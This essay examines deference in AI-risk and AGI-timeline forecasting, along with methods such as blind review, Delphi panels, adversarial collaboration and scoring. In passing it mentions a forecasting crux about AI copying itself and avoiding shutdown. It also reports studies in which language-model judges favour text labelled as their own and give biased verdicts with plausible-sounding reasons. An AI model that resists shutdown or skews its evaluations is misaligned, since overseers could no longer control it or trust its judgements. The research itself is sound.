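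In *The problem of graceful deference*, TsviBT says that people trying to reduce the risk from AGI seem to have put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory" (persuading everyone not to build AGI). He calls this a "distributed correlated failure" and blames deference to Yudkowsky.

Many people would dispute that the group chose wrongly, and even if it did, deference may not have been the cause. TsviBT's evidence is mainly his memory of why he took up decision theory, and he gives knowing mathematics as one of the reasons. A field full of people who like mathematics might have chosen technical research without Yudkowsky's influence. His explanation is plausible, but one person's recollection can't show how much of the group's choice was due to deference.

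### How disclosure changes the reader's estimate

People can disclose deference in several ways, and each gives a listener different information. Suppose that Tom, one of Maria's five readers, also has his own evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. He is now at 6:4, or 60%, while the other four are still at 43%. If Tom's evidence is new to the listener, she should end up at 60% too. But if the five give her only their final credences and she treats them as independent, she multiplies her odds by 3 four times and by 6 once, which takes her to 486:4, or 99%.

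Clarke recommends saying whom you are deferring to and how. In one of his model answers, the speaker has spent half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework but hasn't checked its assumptions. In another, the speaker admits to having no independent view and not knowing whom to defer to. If all five people name Maria, the listener can count the report once and move to 43%, but she still can't tell why Tom is more confident than the rest. *Tools for deferring gracefully* adds that naming a source helps people contain bad information, because a listener who knows that a study is flawed can discount every opinion that rests on it.

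**Giving two numbers.** *Tools for deferring gracefully* also advises anyone who updates on other people's opinions to share the probability they held before doing so. Four of the five would then report an independent impression of 20% and an all-things-considered view of 43%, while Tom would report 33% and 60%. The listener can now see that only Tom has added evidence, and that it doubled his odds from 1:4 to 2:4. Combining his factor of 2 with Maria's factor of 3 brings the listener to 60%. The listener also needs to be told whose views each person deferred to, because the numbers alone would show that other people's views had tripled everyone's odds, but not that those views were Maria's each time.

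**Separating one's own contribution.** From Tom's two numbers, the listener learns how much his evidence moved him but not what it was. If he says that he looked up orders for AI chips, she may realise that her original 20% already took those figures into account, in which case she should go back to 43%. Someone who only defers can still contribute a judgement about whom to trust. In TsviBT's example, a person says that AI alignment is hard according to all the experts whose writing on AI makes sense to her, but that she hasn't tried it herself. Her listeners then know that they would be relying on her choice of experts.

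A person who can't judge Maria's evidence may still be able to say what would make her stop trusting Maria. TsviBT suggests visible errors that matter to the expert's case, a history of plausible arguments that turned out to be wrong, or fake credentials. Suppose the five have said they would drop the report over a serious mistake. If somebody finds one, the listener knows that their agreement no longer supports the report, and she can return to 20%. If they had said nothing, some of them might have stayed at 43% out of habit, and the listener might have thought they had another reason.

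The table adds these disclosures one at a time.

| What the five people disclose | Listener's odds | Listener's credence |
|---|---|---|
| Only their final credences | 486:4 | 99% |
| That they relied on Maria | 3:4 | 43% |
| Their independent impressions too | 6:4 | 60% |
| That Tom used chip orders, which she had already counted | 3:4 | 43% |
| That a serious mistake would end their trust in Maria, and someone finds one | 1:4 | 20% |

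All of this depends on people knowing that they deferred, and experiments such as Cohen's suggest that they often don't. If all five sincerely believed that Maria's arguments had become their own, four might report an independent impression of 43% and Tom one of 60%. The listener would then seem justified in multiplying her odds by 3 four times and by 6 once, which takes her back to 99%. Two-number reporting could then do more harm than a single unexplained figure, which at least leaves her room to wonder where it came from.

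TsviBT lists some signs that a person may be deferring without realising it. She may associate an idea with a particular person, struggle to recall the evidence for it or what would change her mind, feel nervous about saying the opposite, or think it is just what everybody knows. These signs seem sensible, but TsviBT describes them only as reasons to consider the possibility. Nobody appears to have tested whether looking for them makes people's reports more accurate.

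People can sometimes avoid the problem by arguing from a claim they can judge for themselves. If a government should prepare for AGI whether the chance of it arriving by 2035 is 20% or 60%, someone who wants the government to prepare doesn't need to cite Maria. They can argue that even a 20% chance is too high to ignore.

### TsviBT and Wei Dai on whether disclosure is enough

TsviBT thinks his colleagues could have avoided their correlated failure without deferring any less. "We just have to say that we're deferring," he writes. A newcomer who hears the same opinion from everybody doesn't know whose reasons to question unless people name their source. If they say "I think this mainly because Yudkowsky does," the newcomer can check whether Yudkowsky really thinks it and look for flaws in his reasons.

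Wei Dai asked why people hadn't deferred less to Yudkowsky, given Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes, which Dai had argued against at the time. Yudkowsky had hoped a small team could build a safe AI before anyone else, and hadn't worried enough that this would inspire competitors. He had also been too optimistic about how quickly his group would solve its research problems, and had concentrated on one kind of AI risk at the expense of others.

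TsviBT still thought these questions were too hard for a beginner, though he said he had spent years telling newcomers to defer less. He thought his example showed that deference could turn out badly even when people deferred to the best strategic thinker available. Wei Dai suggested that Yudkowsky might be good at explaining the background to strategic decisions but less good at making them, so people could have learned from his writing and still made up their own minds.

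Some of the argument was a misunderstanding, as Wei Dai later acknowledged. He had taken TsviBT to be defending deference to Yudkowsky, which TsviBT denied. But they did disagree about the example, which Wei Dai thought was a poor illustration of unavoidable deference because many of those involved could and should have avoided deferring.

Disclosure corrects how much confidence people place in a view, but it doesn't give them new evidence. If nineteen people adopt the famous forecaster's date and say so, everyone else will know that the group has one opinion, with a typical error of 5 years. That is much better than mistaking it for twenty opinions, but the error would have been about 2 years if the nineteen had worked out their own dates and averaged them with his. Similarly, twenty researchers who admit they chose decision theory because of Yudkowsky are still all working on decision theory.

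Wei Dai seems right that disclosure alone wouldn't have prevented the failure, if it was one. For TsviBT's proposal to work, somebody also has to hear how few people have examined the question and decide to examine it. That is more likely when people are open about deferring, since few people volunteer to examine a question that looks settled. TsviBT also said the group should have been more open to approaches its members didn't want to work on themselves, so he wasn't relying on disclosure alone.

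### Dividing the work of thinking

The strongest reason not to tell everyone to defer less is the time it would take them to work things out for themselves. A commenter under *Dangers of deference* compared deference to a forecasting tournament in which everybody copies the favourite, and called it parasitic. TsviBT replied that people mostly defer, and rightly, because the world is too complicated for anyone to work out alone. He would rather people learned which kinds of deference do the most damage and cut back on those. Another commenter thought "defer less" was good advice for the average effective altruist, though it might be bad advice for the average person.

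A third commenter argued that whether to defer depends on the field. If more than 10,000 experts are each at least 95% sure of their claims, as with many medical questions, a layperson should normally defer. If there are 100 experts and they are about 60% sure, she should look at the evidence herself, or at least tell people that no consensus exists. The commenter put many areas of AI safety in the second group.

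Deferring well also takes some work. *why should i have opinions about ai timelines* starts from the view that there is little point in forming an opinion that cleverer people have probably already formed better. It concludes that "mindful" deference is better than blind deference, and that mindful deference requires serious thought about AI itself.

A participant in another forum discussion proposed that how much people defer should depend on their role. Someone who gives away money needs accurate beliefs now, and should defer whenever others know more. An explorer looks for ideas that others have missed, and should try not to end up with the same beliefs as her colleagues. A forecaster should produce estimates that others can safely rely on, which sometimes means publishing an independent impression or a likelihood ratio instead of a final credence. The same person may play different roles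 on different questions.

A group may need only a few members to work out their own forecasts. In the example of the famous forecaster, suppose that everyone first adopts his date, which is typically off by 5 years. If five of the nineteen then work out their own dates and the group gives each forecast the best weight, its typical error falls to 3.3 years. If the other fourteen do the same, the error falls to 2.1 years, so the first five provide more than half of the improvement. A little independent information also helps in a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of occasionally making public an extra clue, no better than any one person's. With one such clue per thousand people on average, the chance of settling on the right answer rose from 81% to 86%, and with ten it rose to 98%.

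The weakness of dividing people by role is that outsiders can't see the roles. The participant who proposed the roles warned that someone who often defers may not be safe to defer to. Funders are a good example because their grants are public and look like considered judgements. If a foundation supports projects that make sense only if AGI is five years away, a student may assume the foundation has looked into the question itself and agrees with Kokotajlo. If the foundation got its dates from Kokotajlo and says so, she knows she has only one forecast to assess.

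## Methods for comparing forecasts with less weight on the name

A reader can arrange to learn a forecaster's name late, or record how much it changed her own forecast, though she can never see the forecast she would have made if the same arguments had come from someone else. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from peer review and one project on AI risk, and hardly any comes from AI timelines.

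### Hiding names and votes

The Anti-Kibitzer is a browser script that hides the author and vote count of each comment on LessWrong. Its programmer rebuilt it for a new version of the site about ten years after the original. According to *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)*, the aim is to help people judge ideas by their contents instead of their author or popularity. The rebuilt version replaces usernames with coloured bars, so readers can tell when two comments come from the same person without learning who it is.

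*Modesty and diversity* suggests using such a tool in two steps. First you vote and comment with everything hidden, so that you form an independent impression. Then you reveal the names and use them to form your all-things-considered view. You can also revise your opinion of the people involved, for example if one of them was a jerk.

Nobody appears to have measured how much the tool changes its users' judgements. One early user found that some comments they had taken for Yudkowsky's were by other people, and that some good arguments came from people they had dismissed as trolls. The evidence on votes is also weak. *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* describes a test by the pseudonymous writer gwern, who randomly voted posts up or down and left a stock comment explaining each vote. A month later, the average scores of the upvoted and downvoted posts differed by about 10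 points, which was not statistically significant. The test was small, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at a computer science conference where each paper had four reviewers. Two could see the authors' names and two could not. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from leading universities and companies. Differences in quality between papers can't explain this, because every paper was reviewed both ways.

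Hiding names doesn't always help much. Information Matters' *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2022) describes research in which hiding names reduced the advantage of prestige less than the researchers had hoped, and reviewers of the same paper disagreed more. The researchers counted the extra disagreement as a loss of reliability, which may be too harsh. Reviewers who all know a paper is by a famous author share a reason to like it, so without the name they should disagree more even if each judges it just as well. Their errors would also be less correlated, which would make an average of their opinions more useful.

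Hiding authors' names from reviewers probably helps unknown authors the most. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* (2017) found that computer science conferences with single-blind review, where reviewers can see authors' names, had a smaller share of papers from newcomers, especially newcomers who had already published at other conferences. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with reviewers favouring names they know.

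### Recognisable authors and useful names

Readers may recognise an author without seeing the name. Anyone who follows AI timelines would guess who wrote a forecast that mentions an "Automated Coder". Somebody could rewrite the forecast in neutral prose, but the choice of evidence might still reveal the author.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, show that choices of content can reveal who made them. They asked ten language models to pick 20 of 200 ready-made sentences as the basis for a story, 30 times each. The models wrote nothing themselves, so a simple classifier could not use writing style to tell them apart, but it still identified which model had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Human forecasters may well have equally distinctive habits. A wrong guess about authorship also causes trouble,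 because a reader who mistakes a student's essay for Kokotajlo's will give it the weight she gives him.

If blinding does work, it removes useful information. In an earlier example, a reader who could assess only part of an argument was right to give its conclusion 75% if a leading researcher had written it and 60% if an unknown blogger had. If the argument is unsigned and she thinks either author equally likely, she should give it 67.5%, which is 7.5 points away from what she should give if she knew which of them wrote it. That is a good reason to restore the names eventually.

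A commenter under *LessWrong anti-kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)* described another drawback of hiding names. Seeing a respected person's name had often made them consider an opinion they would otherwise have dismissed, and they thought this mattered more than discovering good but overlooked writing by a stranger. They guessed that hiding votes was more useful than hiding names.

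### The Delphi method

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, a panel of experts makes a forecast without knowing who gave which answer. A facilitator asks everyone the same question, and each expert privately gives an estimate and reasons. The facilitator then sends the panel a summary without names, typically the median, the spread and the main reasons. The experts can revise their estimates, and the facilitator may ask anyone far from the median to explain why. After two or more rounds, the median of the final answers usually becomes the panel's forecast.

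When forecasts are anonymous, people can still copy one another, but they can't single out a famous forecaster to copy. In the earlier example, nineteen forecasters were typically off by 10 years. Moving 60% of the way towards a famous forecaster's estimate halved their individual errors but raised the error of the group's average from 2.2 years to 3.2.

Now suppose that a facilitator hides the names and reports only the average date, and all twenty move 60% of the way towards that. Those above the average move down by as much in total as those below it move up, so the average stays where it was and its error is still 2.2 years. The variance of a follower's error is 100 and that of the average's error is about 4.8. Their covariance is 5, because she contributed a twentieth of the average. Her new typical error is:

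√(0.4² × 100 + 0.6² × 4.8 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 5) ≈ 4.5

She does slightly better than she did by copying the famous forecaster, and the group loses nothing. This depends on how accurate he is. If his dates were typically off by only one year, everybody would do best to copy him outright, and they would need to know which forecast was his.

The dates in a Delphi panel still bunch together by the last round, so agreement in that round is weak evidence that the panel is right. Anyone using the panel's forecast should also ask for the first-round answers.

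### Writing down a number first

Someone who expects AGI in 2039 after seeing a forecast of 2030 may have moved from 2045 or may have expected 2039 all along, and she may not remember which. If she spends a few minutes writing down her own forecast and main reasons before she sees the other forecast, she can later work out how much weight she gave it.

But the note reflects everything that changed her estimate, including good arguments. To isolate the name's influence, she needs to record her estimate before reading the forecast, after reading it unsigned, and after learning who wrote it. The difference between the last two estimates shows how much the name moved her.

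It is less clear that estimating first makes people more accurate. The usual experiment on advice can't show whether it does, because everyone estimates first and there is no comparison group. A first estimate could help by adding an independent opinion, or it could hurt if the reader then stays too close to it.

The earlier formula for squared error shows when each is likely, with the reader's own error set at 1 and the adviser's at *v*. If she moves 39% of the way towards the advice, the average in Bailey's meta-analysis, her squared error becomes:

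0.61² + 0.39²*v* = 0.37 + 0.15*v*

If she had formed no opinion and just adopted the advice, her squared error would have been *v*. If the adviser is as accurate as she is, estimating first makes her squared error much smaller (0.52 against 1). The advantage disappears when *v* falls to about 0.44, and if the adviser's squared error is a quarter of hers, estimating first makes her error larger (0.41 against 0.25).

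A newcomer to AI timelines may well be on the wrong side of that line when she reads a careful forecaster. She should still write down her number so she can see how far she moved, but she shouldn't feel bound by it.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

Unlike these methods, an *adversarial collaboration* can help a reader understand why two forecasters disagree. People on opposing sides have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report on one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

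Eleven participants were "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's earlier tournament. The other eleven were "concerned" AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

The project lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each person had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Participants also debated on a private forum, and the skeptics could question AI risk experts from organisations including DeepMind.

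The two sides barely converged. The median skeptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. The debate had little to do with the concerned group's drop. Of the six people who lowered their forecasts, three cited how governments and the public had begun responding to AI. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

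Each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The two sides also agreed on more than their forecasts suggest. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The skeptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%.

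The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the skeptics' median date was 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The skeptics' views rested on an assumption that the world usually changes slowly and a distrust of long theoretical arguments. The concerned group was more willing to rely on such arguments, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

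Participants also looked for *cruxes*, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 25% chance. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would lower her forecast to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. On average, learning the answer would change her forecast by about 7.5 percentage points. Participants suggested around 250 possible cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Even learning that answer would reduce the expected gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

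Another highly informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a change of mind by people the participants trusted would signal surprising new information, but they couldn't rule out conformity. So after two months of examining arguments, participants still expected to learn a lot from what other people believed.

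The project can't show whether structured argument reduces deference. It had no comparison group, the participants weren't anonymous to each other, and the organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly. Academics who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report a little more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers. These are people's own accounts of their reasoning, so they deserve some caution.

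If the median hours were typical, the project took about 1,200 hours of participants' time. An ordinary reader can copy the less time-consuming parts. She can summarize each forecaster's case in a way the forecaster would accept, and name a possible event in the next few years that would change her own mind.

### Scoring forecasts

The *Brier score* measures how close a probability was to what happened. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is:

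(*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. Imagine that one forecaster says there is an 80% chance that AI will pass some test by the end of 2027 and another says 55%. If AI passes, they score 0.04 and about 0.20. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and about 0.30. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. (Some people add up the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles every score.)

The score rewards people for stating what they believe. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect an average score of 0.21 if she says so. If she exaggerates and says 90%, she can expect a worse score, 0.25.

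A single result is weak evidence of skill, since the more cautious forecaster scores better whenever an unlikely failure occurs. Suppose 80% is the right probability for each of a long series of such tests. The bolder forecaster will score better by an average of about 0.06 per question, but the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, so it takes about 41 independent questions before her average lead is twice its standard error.

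Questions about AGI don't come in large sets, and most long-range ones won't have answers for a long time. Rosenberg and colleagues note that earlier evidence on forecasting skill mostly covers geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one comparison of superforecasters with other participants, the average question was open for only 214 days. Most of the questions in the adversarial collaboration will resolve in 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much the answers should change anyone's estimate for 2100.

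Many published timelines are also hard to score even after the date has passed. A median of 2050 can be scored only as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, and it leaves out how likely the forecaster thinks AGI is by 2030 or 2040. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes that nobody deliberately and substantially slows development, so nobody can score it if someone does. Its milestone also depends on what an AI company would prefer to give up, which the company may never reveal. Forecasters could make scoring easier by giving probabilities for several fixed dates and naming a person or organisation to decide whether the event has happened.

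### Asking a language model to judge

Asking a language model to compare two forecasts may not remove the influence of the forecasters' names, because language models can also be swayed by labels. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial subjects. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no source, and the others credited the statement to a person, sometimes of a stated nationality, or to a language model.

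Without labels, the models' average agreement was above 90% for nearly every pairing of writer and judge. Adding labels lowered agreement, most of all when the label was "a person from China". That label reduced agreement by about 6 points on average for DeepSeek's Chinese model, and by about 24 points on international politics. In one case, the model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the statement was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle.

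These labels gave a nationality or the model's name, so they don't show how a famous forecaster's name would affect a model. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work by Marioriyad and colleagues in which models preferred text labelled as an expert's to text labelled as an ordinary human's, which suggests that status matters too. In their own experiment with ten newer models, Chae and colleagues found that a selection scored about 4.9 out of 7 when labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another model's. All ten models gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own.

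A label can change a model's stated reasons along with its verdict. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models chose between literary texts and explained their choices. They picked AI-written text 25.8 percentage points more often when a false label credited it to a human than when the label was correct. A dialect feature that a model praised as "authentic" under a human label became "exaggerated" under an AI label. So a reader can't tell from a sensible-sounding explanation whether the name affected the model's verdict.

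The form of the question also affects how much a label sways a model's judgment. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), false labels shifted models' choice of the best text by up to 50 percentage points, but their ratings of quality by no more than 12. Asking a model to rate each reason separately is therefore safer than asking which forecast is better.

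The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of Germani and Spitale's work, recommends asking a model the same question twice, with and without the source, or checking the answer with a second model. Hiding the source is sensible, but the model may still recognise a well-known forecast from its training. Phrases such as "experts believe" can also lend authority to an unsigned text. *BiasScope* (2026) counts excessive reliance on such phrases as part of the "authority bias" of AI judges.

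### A procedure for two rival forecasts

These methods work better together, though nobody appears to have tested the combination below. In this example, a reader wants to compare the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues with the Forecasting Research Institute's survey. The forecasts are real, but her numbers are invented. She asks a friend to do the first two steps so that she doesn't see the names and dates before forming an opinion.

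To align the definitions, the friend chooses one question that both forecasts can answer, which is whether AGI, as the institute defines it, will arrive by 2039 if nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. The survey's medians imply a 20% chance, but they don't assume that condition. If the friend assumes a one-in-five chance of a slowdown that would rule out AGI by then, the figure becomes 20% ÷ 0.8, or 25%. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that their closest milestone will arrive before 2028, so their figure for 2039 must be at least that high. The friend notes that the two milestones still differ a little.

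To remove the names, the friend collects the main reasons from both forecasts and from published replies, rewrites them in the same plain style, and mixes them into one list. The friend must also cut coined terms, project names, and phrases like "leading researchers agree". The list can't include the headline dates either, because 2027 and 2050 would identify the forecasters immediately. If the friend uses a language model for the rewriting, someone should check that it hasn't dropped any qualifications.

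In one method, the reader sees only the question and writes down her own estimate, such as 30%, with a sentence explaining why. Her estimate may already reflect years of hearing Kokotajlo's arguments, and the procedure can't remove that influence.

She rates each reason by estimating a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as likely she would be to see this evidence if AGI arrives by 2039 as if it doesn't. She gives a 1 to anything she had already taken into account in her 30%.

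| Unsigned reason | Her ratio |
|---|---|
| One AI company's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to, mostly because of AI | 2 |
| Another company's data show only a small increase in the rate of progress | 0.8 |
| AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than some forecasts imply | 0.7 |
| Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks | 1.5 |

If no two reasons rest on the same data, the ratios multiply to 1.68, which raises her odds from 3:7 to 0.72:1, a probability of 42%.

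The friend then restores the names, showing her who made each forecast and what figure they gave. She has already taken the reasons into account, so any further change in her estimate is deference. Her first reaction is to raise it to 55%, largely because she admires Kokotajlo.

**Recording and justifying the movement.** Going from 42% to 55% multiplies her odds by 1.7, so she is treating the names as almost as strong evidence as the doubling in one company's rate of progress. She looks for reasons to do so. The experts in the institute's earlier tournament did better on AI than the superforecasters, but the institute's current experts have a median of 2050, so that record doesn't favour Lifland and colleagues over them. She does think people who have worked on timelines for years will have considered objections she hasn't, but that applies to some of the institute's experts too. She decides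 the names justify a factor of 1.2, which puts her at 46%.

When somebody asks for her forecast, she can say it is 42% based on the reasons alone and 46% after allowing for Lifland and colleagues' expertise. She also writes down a probability for a question that will be settled within a year, such as whether METR's next estimate for Anthropic will be higher than its last, so that she has at least one forecast she can score.
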